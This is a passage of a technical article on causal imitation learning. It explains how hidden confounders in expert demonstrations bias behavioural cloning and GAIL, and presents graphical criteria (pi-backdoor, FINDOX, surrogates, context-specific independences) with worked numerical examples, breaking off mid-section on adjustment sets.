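# Causal imitation learning in Markov decision processes: recovering dynamics and rewards from confounded demonstrations with known causal structure

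## Why recorded transitions mislead an imitator

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an agent that already performs it well. The recorded agent is called the expert, and the program is called the imitator. The approach suits tasks for which nobody can write down a good numerical measure of success, such as driving in traffic, and tasks in which trial and error would harm people, such as treating acutely ill patients.

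Such recordings often leave out something the expert acted on, and causal imitation learning deals with this problem. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe drones that film highway traffic from above. The film captures the cars' speeds and positions but misses the tail lights of the car in front, which the human driver was reacting to. Hospital data can similarly lack patients' socioeconomic status and their caregivers' experience, because of privacy rules or poor record-keeping, as Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mention in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*. An unrecorded variable that affects both the expert's action and the next state or the reward is a hidden confounder. It makes actions look better or worse than they are, and more data of the same kind will not correct this error. Correcting it requires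 outside knowledge of how the data arose.

### Learning from demonstrations

The usual model of acting over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action x, receives a reward y and moves to a next state s' according to transition probabilities. The reward function R(s, x) gives the average reward for taking x in s. The process is "Markov" because the current state contains everything in the past that is relevant to the future. A policy π(x | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. Standard planning algorithms compute the best policy from the transition probabilities and the reward function. The imitator has neither, but it does have demonstrations, which are sequences of the expert's states and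 actions, normally without the rewards.

Behavioural cloning makes the most direct use of recorded transitions. It estimates P(x | s) by supervised learning, treating each recorded state as an input and the recorded action as the correct answer, and uses the estimate as the policy. Even when no variables are hidden, a small error takes the clone into states that the expert seldom visited, where it errs again, and the errors compound. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) gives this as the reason cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data.

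Inverse reinforcement learning looks instead for a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour and then optimises a policy for it. In the version from which Ho and Ermon start, the learner chooses R to maximise

E(expert)[R] − max over π of ( E(π)[R] + H(π) ),

where E(·)[R] is the return under R and H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. A good R is one under which the expert's return compares as well as possible with that of its best rival. Each candidate R calls for the solution of a whole reinforcement learning problem, which makes the procedure slow.

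Ho and Ermon's own method, generative adversarial imitation learning or GAIL, takes a shortcut through the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

ρπ(s, x) = π(x | s) · Σ over t of γ^t P(state at time t is s, under π).

The return of a policy π is the sum of R(s, x) ρπ(s, x) over all pairs (s, x), where ρπ is the policy's occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same return under every reward function, so an imitator can match the expert's return by matching its occupancy measure, without knowing the reward. Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by policy optimisation is equivalent to this matching, with the reward function as the multiplier that enforces the match.

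In practice GAIL alternates between two steps. The imitator runs its current policy in the environment and collects state-action pairs. A classifier D(s, x), the discriminator, learns to estimate the probability that a pair came from the expert, by raising

E(expert)[log D(s, x)] + E(π)[log(1 − D(s, x))].

The policy then takes a reinforcement learning step that lowers the same quantity, moving the policy towards pairs that the discriminator misclassifies as the expert's. (Ho and Ermon swap the two labels in their formula, which makes no difference.) With the best possible discriminator, the quantity equals, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are equal. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still presents GAIL in this form. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert's performance with every size of dataset that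 Ho and Ermon tried, while cloning never passed 60% of it. On a simpler reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. The experts were policies trained in the same simulators, so the imitator could observe everything they acted on.

Ruan and colleagues write the matching problem as a contest, which brings its premises into the open:

ν* = min over π, max over R in 𝓡, of Σ over s, x of R(s, x) · [ρE(s, x) − ρπ(s, x)].

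Here ρE is the expert's occupancy measure and 𝓡 is a family of reward functions that contains the true one. The imitator picks a policy, and an adversary then picks the reward function in 𝓡 under which that policy does worst relative to the expert. If ν* ≤ 0, the imitator does at least as well as the expert whichever function in 𝓡 is the true reward. But the formula multiplies both occupancy measures by the same R, so it is valid only if a given action in a given state yields the same reward for the imitator as for the expert. A hidden confounder breaks this assumption.

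### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Stating the problem exactly requires a notation that distinguishes observing an action from performing it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) bases its notation on the structural causal model, which has four parts: background variables U from outside the model, variables V inside it, a function for each variable in V that computes its value from U and other variables in V, and a probability distribution over U. Drawing values for U and evaluating the functions in order generates a row of data, and the resulting distribution over V is the observational distribution.

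An intervention do(x) replaces the function that normally produces the action with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. Running the altered model on the same distribution of U gives the interventional distribution. Similarly, do(π) replaces the expert's decision rule with the imitator's policy π.

Ruan and colleagues model a Markov decision process in which the next state is s' = f(s, x, u) and the reward is y = g(s, x, u), with a fresh u at every step. The expert chooses the action x = h(s, u). The imitator has no access to u, so it must choose x based on s alone.

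A causal diagram shows the structure of such a model without the numbers. It has a node for each variable in V, an arrow from one variable to another if the first may enter the function of the second, and a two-headed arrow between two variables that share a hidden cause. The diagram's assumptions are in its missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out an influence, while an arrow that is present means only that the influence may exist. The expert's diagram has two-headed arrows between x and s' and between x and y. The imitator's diagram lacks them because u no longer affects the choice of x.

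The independences implied by the diagram can be found with a rule called d-separation. Dependence can pass along a path of arrows, with or against their direction, unless the path is blocked. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a chain (a → b → c) or at the source of a fork (a ← b → c) blocks the path. A variable where two arrowheads meet (a → b ← c) blocks the path unless one conditions on it or on something it influences. If conditioning on a set of variables leaves every path between a and c blocked, then a and c are independent given that set in every distribution that the diagram allows. The two-headed arrow between x and s' stands for the fork x ← u → s', which only conditioning on u would block, and u is not recorded.

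### Observed and interventional transitions

The observed transition P(s' | s, x) is the frequency with which s' followed when the expert took x in s. The interventional transition P(s' | s, do(x)) is the probability of s' when the imitator itself sets the action to x. Splitting each by the value of u gives

P(s' | s, x) = Σ over u of P(s' | s, x, u) · P(u | s, x)

P(s' | s, do(x)) = Σ over u of P(s' | s, x, u) · P(u).

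Both lines have the same first factor, which describes how the environment behaves, but they weight it differently. When the expert picks x partly because of u, observing x gives evidence about u, so the record mixes the effect of the action with the circumstances that prompted it. When the imitator sets x without regard to u, the action gives no evidence about u, which keeps its ordinary distribution. The same two lines hold for the reward, with y in place of s'.

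Causal consistency is the condition that P(s' | s, x) = P(s' | s, do(x)) and P(y | s, x) = P(y | s, do(x)) for every state and action. It holds if the expert's choice depends only on s and private randomness. It also holds if the expert used unrecorded information that has no bearing on the next state or the reward. Under causal consistency, the imitator can estimate the transition probabilities by counting recorded transitions, and the guarantee behind GAIL applies.

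Demonstrations alone cannot establish causal consistency. For any table of observed transitions, there is an unconfounded process that generates the same data, with the table's entries as the true effects of the actions. A confounded process may generate the same data too. Assuming causal consistency therefore requires knowledge about the expert, for instance that it was a program whose inputs are all in the log.

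### The two-action example

A small example shows how badly recorded transitions can mislead an imitator. From a single starting state, the expert chooses x = 1 or x = 0, and the next state is either good or bad. The expert also sees a variable U, hidden from the imitator, which equals 1 with probability 1/2.

| | U = 1 | U = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this value of U | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that the expert takes x = 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
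| Probability of the good state after x = 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Probability of the good state after x = 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Each action accounts for half of the record. Among the cases with x = 1, however, U equals 1 in 90%, because that is when the expert favours x = 1; among the cases with x = 0, it equals 1 in only 10%. The observed transitions are therefore

P(good | x = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

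P(good | x = 0) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.62.

An imitator that sets the action itself meets both values of U equally often:

P(good | do(x = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

P(good | do(x = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70.

In the data, x = 1 leads by 22 points, but it trails by 10 when the imitator acts. These are exact probabilities, so the reversal is not due to sampling error, and a million more demonstrations would only bring the estimates closer to 0.84 and 0.62.

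| Who acts, and how | Reaches the good state |
|---|---|
| The expert | 73% |
| The best policy that ignores U (always x = 0) | 70% |
| A clone that copies the expert's 50/50 frequencies | 65% |
| A planner that trusts the observed transitions (always x = 1) | 60% |

The expert's 73% is the average of 84% and 62%, and the clone's 65% is the average of 60% and 70%. The clone takes each action as often as the expert did but loses the match between action and circumstance that gave the expert its advantage. The planner does worst, although it would have predicted 84% for itself.

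GAIL has the same problem, even though it runs its policy in the real environment and needs no estimate of the transition probabilities. Suppose arriving in the good state gives a reward of 1 and arriving in the bad state gives 0. The expert's occupancy measure puts a weight of 0.73γ on the good state, while policies that ignore U can put between 0.60γ and 0.70γ there. If 𝓡 contains this reward function, ν* is at least 0.03γ, and the guarantee cannot be obtained. More generally, every occupancy measure satisfies a balance equation: the weight on a state equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the inflow from other states. The expert's measure satisfies this equation under the observed transitions, but an imitator's measure must satisfy it under the interventional ones, so it may be impossible for any imitator to match the expert's measure.

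A reversal like this can occur with ordinary numbers. Bareinboim and colleagues give a clinical example in which physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everybody else, and only younger patients recover. With one choice of parameters, the recorded recovery rates are 0% for treatment 0 and 37.5% for treatment 1. If the treatments were assigned regardless of age, the rates would be 40% and 30%. Treatment 0 is better, but it looks worthless in the records because the physicians gave it only to patients whom neither treatment could help.

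It is harder to judge how often standard methods fail this badly outside such constructions. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tests imitation methods on a suite of confounded environments and reports that every method without a causal correction failed to learn meaningful behaviour, while corrected methods sometimes surpassed the expert. Because the environments were designed to be confounded, this result is evidence of how severe the problem can be, but not of how common it is in ordinary datasets.

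### Dynamics, reward and policy as separate targets

"Recovering what the expert knew" can mean learning the dynamics, the reward function, or only a policy that performs as well as the expert did, and success at one does not ensure success at the others. The dynamics, meaning the interventional transition probabilities, let an imitator plan for another goal in the same environment. The reward function lets it pursue the expert's goal in a different environment.

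Zhang and colleagues call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. They call expert performance imitable if some policy computable from the data matches it in every model that fits the causal diagram. Suppose that an action x affects an unrecorded reward y only through an intermediate variable w, and that no hidden variable confounds them. The expert's return is not identifiable, because y is missing from the data and no policy's return can be computed without it. The expert's performance is still imitable, because copying the expert's action frequencies reproduces the distribution of w, and therefore that of y.

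An imitator can also fall short of the expert when the effect of every policy is computable. Suppose a hidden fair coin U affects both x and y, and x again acts only through w. If y is recorded, a classical result called the front-door criterion makes it possible to compute the effect of every policy. Zhang and colleagues give a model with this diagram in which the expert always obtains the reward and any policy that does not use U obtains it half of the time, so the imitator's shortfall can be calculated exactly. Similarly, in the two-action example, an imitator given the true values 0.60 and 0.70 knows the dynamics perfectly, but it will choose x = 0 and reach only 70%.

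The reward is also hard to recover because a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Behaviour alone therefore never identifies a single reward function, and inverse methods have to restrict the candidates in advance. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) does not fully count GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning because it returns a policy and no reward function.

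What an imitator can learn also depends on which variables the confounder affects. In a driving example from Ruan and colleagues, slippery roads affect the driver's action and the reward but don't bias the recorded transitions, so the imitator can learn the dynamics but not the reward. In their hospital example, the hidden variable affects the treatment and the patient's next state, so only the reward can be learned. They prove that if the confounder affects both the reward and the next state as well as the action, no policy is guaranteed to match the expert without further assumptions, though the data still bound the transitions and rewards.

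### Confounders the expert sees, and noise that neither party sees

So far the expert has known the value of U and used it. Hidden variables can also disturb the record without the expert's knowledge, and Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, argue that the two cases need different treatment. Their example is airline pricing. Experts set profit margins in the light of seasonal patterns and events that the dataset omits; these are expert-observed confounders. The price that customers pay also moves with operating costs, which the experts did not know when they set the margin and which are missing from the dataset too. Costs of this kind are confounding noise. The recorded action is then the sum of a decision and a disturbance:

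recorded action = πE(s, o) + e,

where πE is the expert's policy, o the part of the hidden information that the expert saw, and e the noise, with an average of zero.

An average of zero might suggest that the noise washes out in a large sample. It does so only if e is unrelated to what the clone conditions on. Suppose that fuel costs rise and stay high for a month. Prices go up, bookings fall, and prices are still up when the next entry goes into the log. Weak bookings and high prices now occur together in the data, and a clone will learn to raise prices when bookings are weak, which no expert intended. In symbols, a clone that conditions on the whole recorded history h learns

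E[action | h] = E[πE(s, o) | h] + E[e | h],

and the last term is not zero when the noise persists. Shao and colleagues note that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the expert's.

The imitator should aim for the first term on the right, which is the expert's decision averaged over o given the history. A longer history helps with this, since past states and actions contain information about what the expert saw. But they also contain information about past noise, so a method that helps with the expert's private knowledge can worsen the problem caused by noise. In a related failure called causal confusion, a learner relies on features of earlier states that accompany the expert's action without causing it. Work on causal confusion usually assumes that nothing is hidden, but Shao and colleagues point out that one can model the spurious link as a hidden variable that affects both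 the earlier states and the current action.

Noise in the expert's actions can also make the recorded behaviour a poor target for imitation. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a shop where an operating error distorts the inventory manager's orders on nine days out of ten and also affects the next day's stock and the profit. In the recorded data, an empty shelf with no order is followed by a full shelf the next day with probability 0.1, but the probability is 0.82 when the decision not to order is set by intervention. An automated policy that applies the manager's rule without the error earns a discounted profit of 8.2, compared with 1 for the manager.

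The two-action example fits either reading. If U is a disturbance that pushes the recorded action towards 1 or 0 without the expert's knowledge, every figure in the first table can stay the same. The observed transition probabilities are still 0.84 and 0.62 and the interventional ones 0.60 and 0.70, so the error in the dynamics is unchanged. But the 73% no longer measures skill, and an imitator can no longer infer from the recorded actions what the expert meant to do.

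## When the diagram alone shows which observations to copy from

An imitator can sometimes match an expert who acted on unrecorded information, and do so without estimating transition probabilities or rewards. It copies the expert's action frequencies, as a clone does, but conditions them on a carefully chosen set of recorded variables. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a driving example. A human driver reacts to horns from cars behind and to the side. A self-driving car without a microphone cannot hear them, but its cameras show all the surrounding cars, which is enough to work out what the driver heard. If the side camera is missing, the car may do no better than chance.

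Their numerical version uses the exclusive-or operation, where a ⊕ b is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise. The sign ¬ turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Let f, b and c represent the traffic in front, behind and to the side, each set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip. The horn equals f ⊕ b ⊕ c, and the driver's action x copies the horn. The reward is y = ¬x ⊕ f ⊕ b ⊕ c, which is always 1 for the driver because x equals f ⊕ b ⊕ c and any value cancels with itself (a ⊕ a = 0). An imitator that records f, b and c can compute the same action and also earn 1. If it doesn't record c, every policy earns 0.5 on average.

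### The π-backdoor criterion for a single action

Zhang and colleagues found the exact condition that separates the two cases. The imitator may base its action x on recorded variables that x does not influence. A set Z of such variables satisfies the π-backdoor criterion if Z blocks every path between x and the reward y once all arrows out of x have gone from the diagram. Deleting those arrows takes away the effects of the action, so any connection that remains comes from common causes. The expert's performance is imitable if and only if some set Z passes this test, and the imitating policy is then

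π(x | z) = P(x | z),

the expert's action frequencies given the values z of the variables in Z. In the horn example the set {f, b, c} passes. Without the side camera, the path x ← horn ← c → y runs entirely through unrecorded variables, and nothing can block it.

The tail lights that the drone footage misses create the same kind of path. In Zhang and colleagues' model, z is a single bit that stands for the recorded speeds and positions, U is a hidden fair coin, and L is the unrecorded tail light:

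L = z ⊕ U

x = z ⊕ ¬L

y = x ⊕ z ⊕ L.

Substituting the second line into the third gives y = ¬L ⊕ L = 1, so the expert always earns the reward. Substituting the first line into the second gives x = ¬U. Because U is independent of z, the clone learns P(x = 1 | z) = 0.5 for every value of z. When the clone acts, it chooses x independently of U, so its reward y = x ⊕ U averages 0.5. The clone therefore earns half of what the expert earns, even though it reproduces P(x | z) exactly. No other policy based on z does better, since z contains no information about U. If the tail light influenced the driver but did not directly affect the reward, the arrow L → y would be absent, {z} would pass the test, and the same clone would match the expert.

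The proof that the criterion is sufficient takes two lines:

P(y) = Σ over x, z of P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | do(x), z)

P(y | do(π)) = Σ over x, z of P(z) · π(x | z) · P(y | do(x), z).

The first line describes the expert. It holds because Z blocks the common causes, so observing x and setting x give the same distribution of y once z is known. The second line describes an imitator that follows a policy based on z. Choosing π(x | z) = P(x | z) makes the two lines identical. The last factor, which describes how the reward responds to the action, is the same in both, so the imitator doesn't need to know it and the method works even when the reward isn't recorded.

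To prove necessity, Zhang and colleagues construct a model in which every policy fails. If no set passes the test, the diagram reduces to one that contains a chain

x ↔ z1 ↔ z2 ↔ … ↔ zn ↔ y,

in which each zi is a recorded variable that influences the reward. Put a fair coin on each two-headed arrow and let every variable be the exclusive-or of its inputs. Under the expert, each coin reaches y by two routes and cancels, so y never varies, and its constant value can count as success. An imitator that sets x itself removes one of the routes of the first coin, which no longer cancels. To restore the match, the imitator would have to infer that coin from z1, …, zn. But turning over all the coins at once changes the first coin and leaves every zi as it was, so the recorded variables give no hint of its value. Every policy then succeeds half of the time.

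A failed test therefore means that in some model that fits the diagram, no imitator can match the expert. In the real environment, an imitator may fall short by much less than in that model. In the two-action example, no set blocks the path between the action and the outcome, yet the clone reaches the good state 65% of the time, compared with 73% for the expert.

Searching for Z requires testing only one set, which contains every permitted input that is an ancestor of x or y, meaning that a chain of arrows leads from it to x or y. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) prove in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* that if this set fails, every other set fails too.

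The restriction to ancestors matters because an extra input can make imitation worse. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a modified version of highD, a dataset of drone recordings from German highways. The action was the driver's speed, and the recorded variables were the speed of the car in front and the braking of a car on the left. A hidden tail light influenced both the driver and the car on the left, while hidden weather influenced both the car on the left and the reward. Two arrowheads therefore meet at the left-hand car's braking, and conditioning on it opens a previously closed path between the driver's speed and the reward. The gap between the imitator's and the expert's reward distributions, measured as the sum of absolute differences in probability, was 0.0018 for a policy based on the front car's speed alone and 0.2937 for one that used both variables.

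### Imitability and identifiability

The π-backdoor criterion explains the two earlier examples, in which it was possible either to match the expert or to predict a policy's effect, but not both. In the first, x → w → y with y unrecorded, deleting the arrow out of x disconnects x from y. The empty set therefore satisfies the criterion, and the imitator can copy P(x) even though its return is not identifiable.

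The second diagram adds a two-headed arrow between x and y. That arrow survives the deletion and no recorded variable lies on it, so no set passes. If y is recorded, the front-door formula still gives the effect of each action through w, provided that every combination of x and w occurs in the data. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, w always equals x, so the example needs a small change to meet this condition. Let x = U, w = x ⊕ N and y = U ⊕ ¬w, where U is a fair coin and N equals 1 with probability 0.1. The expert's average reward is 0.9, and the formula gives 0.5 for both actions. An imitator can therefore calculate each policy's expected reward and see that none matches the expert's.

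### Several actions in sequence

Most tasks involve a series of actions x1, …, xn, and an early action can affect what the expert would have seen and done later. Kumor and colleagues extended the criterion to this case. Each action xi gets its own set Zi of variables recorded before it, which may include earlier actions. The sets satisfy the sequential π-backdoor criterion if every action passes the following check:

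1. Remove all arrows into the later actions xi+1, …, xn.
2. For each later action xj, draw an arrow from every member of Zj to xj. The result is the modified graph for xi, in which the imitator's rules have replaced the expert's from step i + 1 onwards.
3. In this graph, confirm that at least one of two conditions holds. Either Zi blocks every path between xi and y once the arrows out of xi have been deleted, or no chain of arrows leads from xi to y.

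The first condition is the single-action criterion applied to the modified graph. The second covers an action that no longer affects the reward, given how the imitator acts afterwards. If every action meets at least one condition, the imitator matches the expert by following P(xi | zi) at each step.

The proof works backwards from the last action. There are no later actions to modify, so the single-action result applies, and the imitator can take over this decision without changing the distribution of the reward y. This gives a new process in which the expert makes every decision but the last. The same argument then applies to the second-to-last action in the new process, and so on back to x1.

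A medical example, based on a diagram from Kumor and colleagues, shows how an action can meet the second condition even though the imitator cannot copy it correctly. A physician chooses a first drug x1 after noticing an unrecorded symptom U. A note w records which drug the patient received, and the physician later chooses a second drug x2 to match the note. Between the two prescriptions, a laboratory result v also reveals U. The patient recovers (y) if the second drug matches v. The diagram contains the arrows x1 → w → x2 → y and v → y, and a two-headed arrow between x1 and v. If U is a fair coin flip and x1, w, x2 and v each copy their input exactly, all of the physician's patients recover.

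The imitator must choose x1 before v is available, so it can only guess. If it then copies the physician's rule for the second drug, P(x2 | w), a wrong guess carries over to x2, and half of the patients recover. If it uses P(x2 | v) instead, all of them recover. The physician never consulted v, but in the records x2 always agrees with v, and v does not depend on the imitator's first choice. Basing x2 on v removes the arrow from w to x2, so x1 no longer affects the reward and satisfies the second condition. If the laboratory result came back after the second prescription, however, no policy could match the physician in every model that fits the diagram.

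Causal inference already had a backdoor criterion for sequences of actions, and it does not solve this problem. That older criterion gives conditions under which recorded data reveal the effect of a fixed sequence of actions. Kumor and colleagues construct a case in which the older criterion holds and imitation fails. There are two hidden fair coins, U1 and U2, and

x1 = U1, v = U1 ⊕ U2, x2 = v, y = ¬(x1 ⊕ x2 ⊕ U2).

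Each coin appears twice in y and cancels, so the expert always earns 1. The sets Z1 = {} and Z2 = {v} satisfy the older criterion. For x1, that criterion deletes all arrows into x2, and the only remaining connection between x1 and y runs through v, where two arrowheads meet and block it. But the imitator will choose x2 in response to v, and in the modified graph for x1 the path x1 ↔ v → x2 → y is open. Nothing can block this path at the first action, because v has not yet been recorded. The imitator must set x1 without knowing U1, and v alone does not reveal U2, so every policy earns 0.5.

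### Finding the sets with FINDOX

The sets depend on each other, which makes the search harder than in the single-action case. In the medical example, {w}, {x1} and {v} are all valid choices for x2 on its own, but only {v} allows x1 to meet the criterion too. Trying every combination would take exponential time in the number of variables, but Kumor and colleagues' algorithm FINDOX completes the search in polynomial time.

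FINDOX builds a set of actions and other recorded variables whose influence on the reward the imitator can either reproduce or cut off. It goes through the variables from last to first, repeating until the set stops changing. It adds a variable if everything that variable directly affects is already in the set and if variables recorded before the relevant later action can separate it from those that share hidden causes with it. It can also add an action based on what was recorded before that action.

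In the medical example the steps are as follows.

- The second drug x2 joins first, because w separates it from everything else. If the algorithm stopped here, the rule for the second drug would be P(x2 | w).
- The note w joins next. It affects only x2, and x1 separates it from the rest. The rule would now be P(x2 | x1).
- The laboratory result v stays out, because it affects the reward directly.
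- The first drug x1 joins, because it affects only w, and because v, with which it shares a hidden cause, is on record before the second prescription.

The collection is now {x1, w, x2}. To turn FINDOX's output into a policy, the imitator uses the smallest set of recorded variables that separates the collection from all others, which here is {v}. It therefore draws the first drug from P(x1) and the second from P(x2 | v).

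Kumor and colleagues prove that the expert's performance is imitable exactly when every action ends up in the collection. Bareinboim and colleagues call the condition the imitation backdoor and note that the proof of necessity covers only imitators that may use every variable preceding each action. If an imitator can use fewer variables, a set that passes still guarantees a match, but the proof does not show that imitation is impossible when no such set is found. They also let y stand for several outcomes with an unknown reward function. Since the imitator reproduces the distribution of those outcomes, it matches the expert's return under any such function.

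To test the criterion, Kumor and colleagues drew 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams with two actions. They compared four ways of choosing the inputs for behavioural cloning and measured the average gap between the expert's and the imitator's expected reward. In the table, v is the one recorded covariate in each diagram.

| Diagram | Sequential π-backdoor | π-backdoor for each action separately | The expert's own recorded inputs | All recorded variables |
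|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using v introduces bias | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| The expert ignored v, but the imitator needs it | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| v arrives between the two actions | 0.04% | reports "not imitable" | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| Not imitable | reports "not imitable" | reports "not imitable" | 0.19% | 0.19% |

The sequential criterion is right in all four rows; gaps of 0.04% or 0.05% are sampling error. Both of the usual rules of thumb can fail. Using every observation fails in the first row, and using what the expert used fails in the second. The worst average error is only about a quarter of one percent, whereas the imitator loses half of the reward in the constructed examples. Randomly drawn models seldom resemble the exclusive-or models in the proofs, so the table supports the theory but doesn't show that the wrong inputs usually reduce the reward by much. In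 a second test, on highD data altered to fit a deliberately difficult model, the sequential criterion came close to the expert's performance, while both rules of thumb gave biased policies.

### When the numbers in the data help

The criteria so far use only the diagram, so a policy has to work in every model that the diagram allows. The recorded probabilities rule out many of those models. Zhang and colleagues show that a policy that works may then exist even though the graphical test fails.

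Take again the diagram x → w → y with a two-headed arrow between x and y, and suppose for the moment that y is recorded. Let

x = U1 ⊕ U2, w = x ⊕ N, y = w ⊕ U2,

where U1 and U2 each equal 1 with probability 0.9 and N equals 1 with probability 0.1. The expert earns 0.82 on average. The front-door formula shows that always choosing x = 0 earns 0.82 as well, while always choosing x = 1 earns 0.18. So the imitator matches the expert by always choosing 0. A clone that copies the expert's frequencies chooses 0 in 82% of cases and earns only about 0.70.

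If y is not recorded, the imitator needs a stand-in. An imitation surrogate is a set of recorded variables through which any change in the way x is chosen must pass to affect y. Consider a diagram x → w → q → y in which a hidden variable affects both x and q. The graphical test fails because of the path x ↔ q → y. But q is a surrogate, so

P(y | do(π)) = Σ over q of P(y | q) · P(q | do(π)).

The factor P(y | q) is unknown, but it is the same for the expert and the imitator. A policy that reproduces the expert's distribution of q must therefore reproduce the distribution of y. The front-door formula gives the effect of each action on q, and if x and q are binary, the imitator needs the probability of x = 0 that solves one linear equation:

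π(x = 0) = [P(q = 1 | do(x = 1)) − P(q = 1)] / [P(q = 1 | do(x = 1)) − P(q = 1 | do(x = 0))].

(Zhang and colleagues print the expressions for x = 0 and x = 1 the other way round.) The answer is a valid probability only if the expert's P(q = 1) lies between the values that the two actions produce. In the two-action example, the expert reaches the good state more often than the imitator does with either action, so no mixture of the two can match the expert's P(q = 1).

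Zhang and colleagues' algorithm IMITATE automates the search. It lists sets of policy inputs for which the effect on y would be identifiable if y were recorded, and looks for a surrogate for each set. If the effect on the surrogate is identifiable, the algorithm tries to solve the matching equations. Any policy it returns is correct, but a correct policy may exist even when it returns none.

The formulas are hard to evaluate directly when the variables are images or otherwise large. But if an effect is identifiable, meaning the diagram and the data determine it uniquely, then every model that fits both gives the same answer. One can therefore train neural networks to fit them and run the interventions inside the trained model. Zhang and colleagues did this with the diagram above, using pictures of handwritten zeros and ones for w. The gap to the expert's reward distribution, measured as in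 the highway test, was 0.0634 for their method and 0.1900 for a clone that copied P(x).

### Independences that hold only in some contexts

An arrow in a causal diagram indicates that one variable may influence another, but not when. Jamshidi and colleagues also use knowledge of when the influence is absent. In their driving example, the expert's speed depends on a speed limit that is missing from the data and also affects the reward. In heavy traffic, the expert's speed no longer depends on the limit, so they label the arrow from the limit to the action "absent in heavy traffic". In that context, the hidden path between action and reward through the limit disappears, and copying works.

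Suppose that a hidden variable influences the action only in light traffic and the reward only in heavy traffic. The ordinary diagram contains both arrows, so the π-backdoor test fails. But one of the two arrows is missing in each context, so the imitator can match the expert by copying the action frequencies separately for light and heavy traffic. Jamshidi and colleagues' first algorithm uses this idea by drawing a reduced diagram for each combination of context values, running the single-action test in each, and joining the resulting policies. They prove that passing in every context is always necessary for matching the expert overall. It is also sufficient if the context variables are influenced only by one another.

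The number of contexts can grow exponentially, and there is probably no fast general method for deciding whether the expert is imitable. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by translating logical formulas into labelled diagrams. Each clause of a formula becomes a link in a hidden chain between the action and the reward, and the link is present only in contexts that satisfy the clause. The chain is open in some context exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Deciding whether the expert is imitable therefore also decides whether the formula can be true, which no known algorithm can do efficiently for all formulas.

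Context can also make the effect on a surrogate identifiable. For example, suppose a company sets a price, sales determine an unrecorded profit, and hidden demand affects both price and sales. During a recession, the price no longer depends on demand. The imitator can therefore use recession records to estimate how sales respond to price without confounding, then find a policy that reproduces the expert's sales figures in all periods. The formula applies the recession response to boom years too, so it assumes that the state of the economy affects sales only through the price, which few economists would accept for a real company.

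On synthetic data from an extended version of this model, the expert's average reward was 1.367. Jamshidi and colleagues' method averaged 1.358, and two clones that did not use the context information averaged 1.194 and 1.193. The researchers also generated random diagrams in which each variable was hidden with probability 1/6. Labels tied to only three context variables noticeably raised the share of these diagrams in which the expert could be imitated.

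### What the diagram has to contain

All of these experiments date from 2023 or earlier and are small, with one or two actions and simulated or altered data. The experimenters supplied the correct diagram, so the results confirm that the methods work when the diagram is right, but they do not show whether anyone could draw the right one for a real task.

This requirement is demanding because the diagram must show which variables influence the expert's action, in what order they become available, and which of them share hidden causes. It must also show every variable that directly affects the reward and every hidden cause that the reward shares with another variable. Because the reward is unrecorded, no independence test on the data can check this part of the diagram. Kumor and colleagues say that needing a supplied diagram is a main limitation of their method, but argue that any agent in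 an environment with hidden variables needs some knowledge of this kind.

Adding an arrow to the diagram never makes the graphical tests easier to pass, because a set that blocks all paths in a diagram with extra arrows also blocks them in the diagram without those arrows. Someone who is unsure whether the weather affects the reward can therefore draw the arrow and run the test, and a positive result will hold whether or not the arrow belongs there. Drawing every doubtful arrow means that more problems come out as not imitable, but leaving out an arrow that belongs in the diagram can make the test pass when it should fail.

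For Markov decision processes, the graphical test often finds no set of observations to copy from. If a hidden variable affects both the action and the next state, and the next state matters for later rewards, the path x ↔ s' → y is open. Only s' could block it, and the imitator cannot observe s' before acting. The test can still succeed if recorded variables capture what the expert reacted to, as the cameras did in the horn example, or if the expert's private information has no separate influence on later states and rewards. Any set it finds can also be used in inverse reinforcement learning, where an imitator may be able to surpass the expert.

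## Computing transition probabilities from covariates, mediators and proxies

When an imitator can't safely copy the demonstrator using any set of observations, it can still try to learn how the environment responds to its own actions, and then plan. It can compute the interventional transition P(s' | s, do(x)) from the observed transition P(s' | s, x) if the log also contains the confounder, a mediator between the action and the next state, or a noisy proxy for the confounder.

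### Adjusting for a confounder in the log

The expert's private information is sometimes on record after all, although the imitator will have to act without it. A hospital may, for instance, add a test result to the file weeks after the treatment. Call this recorded information z. In the simplest diagram, z influences both the action and the next state (x ← z → s'), and x also influences s' directly. More generally, z is an adjustment set if x influences none of its members and if z and s together block every non-causal path between x and s'. Then

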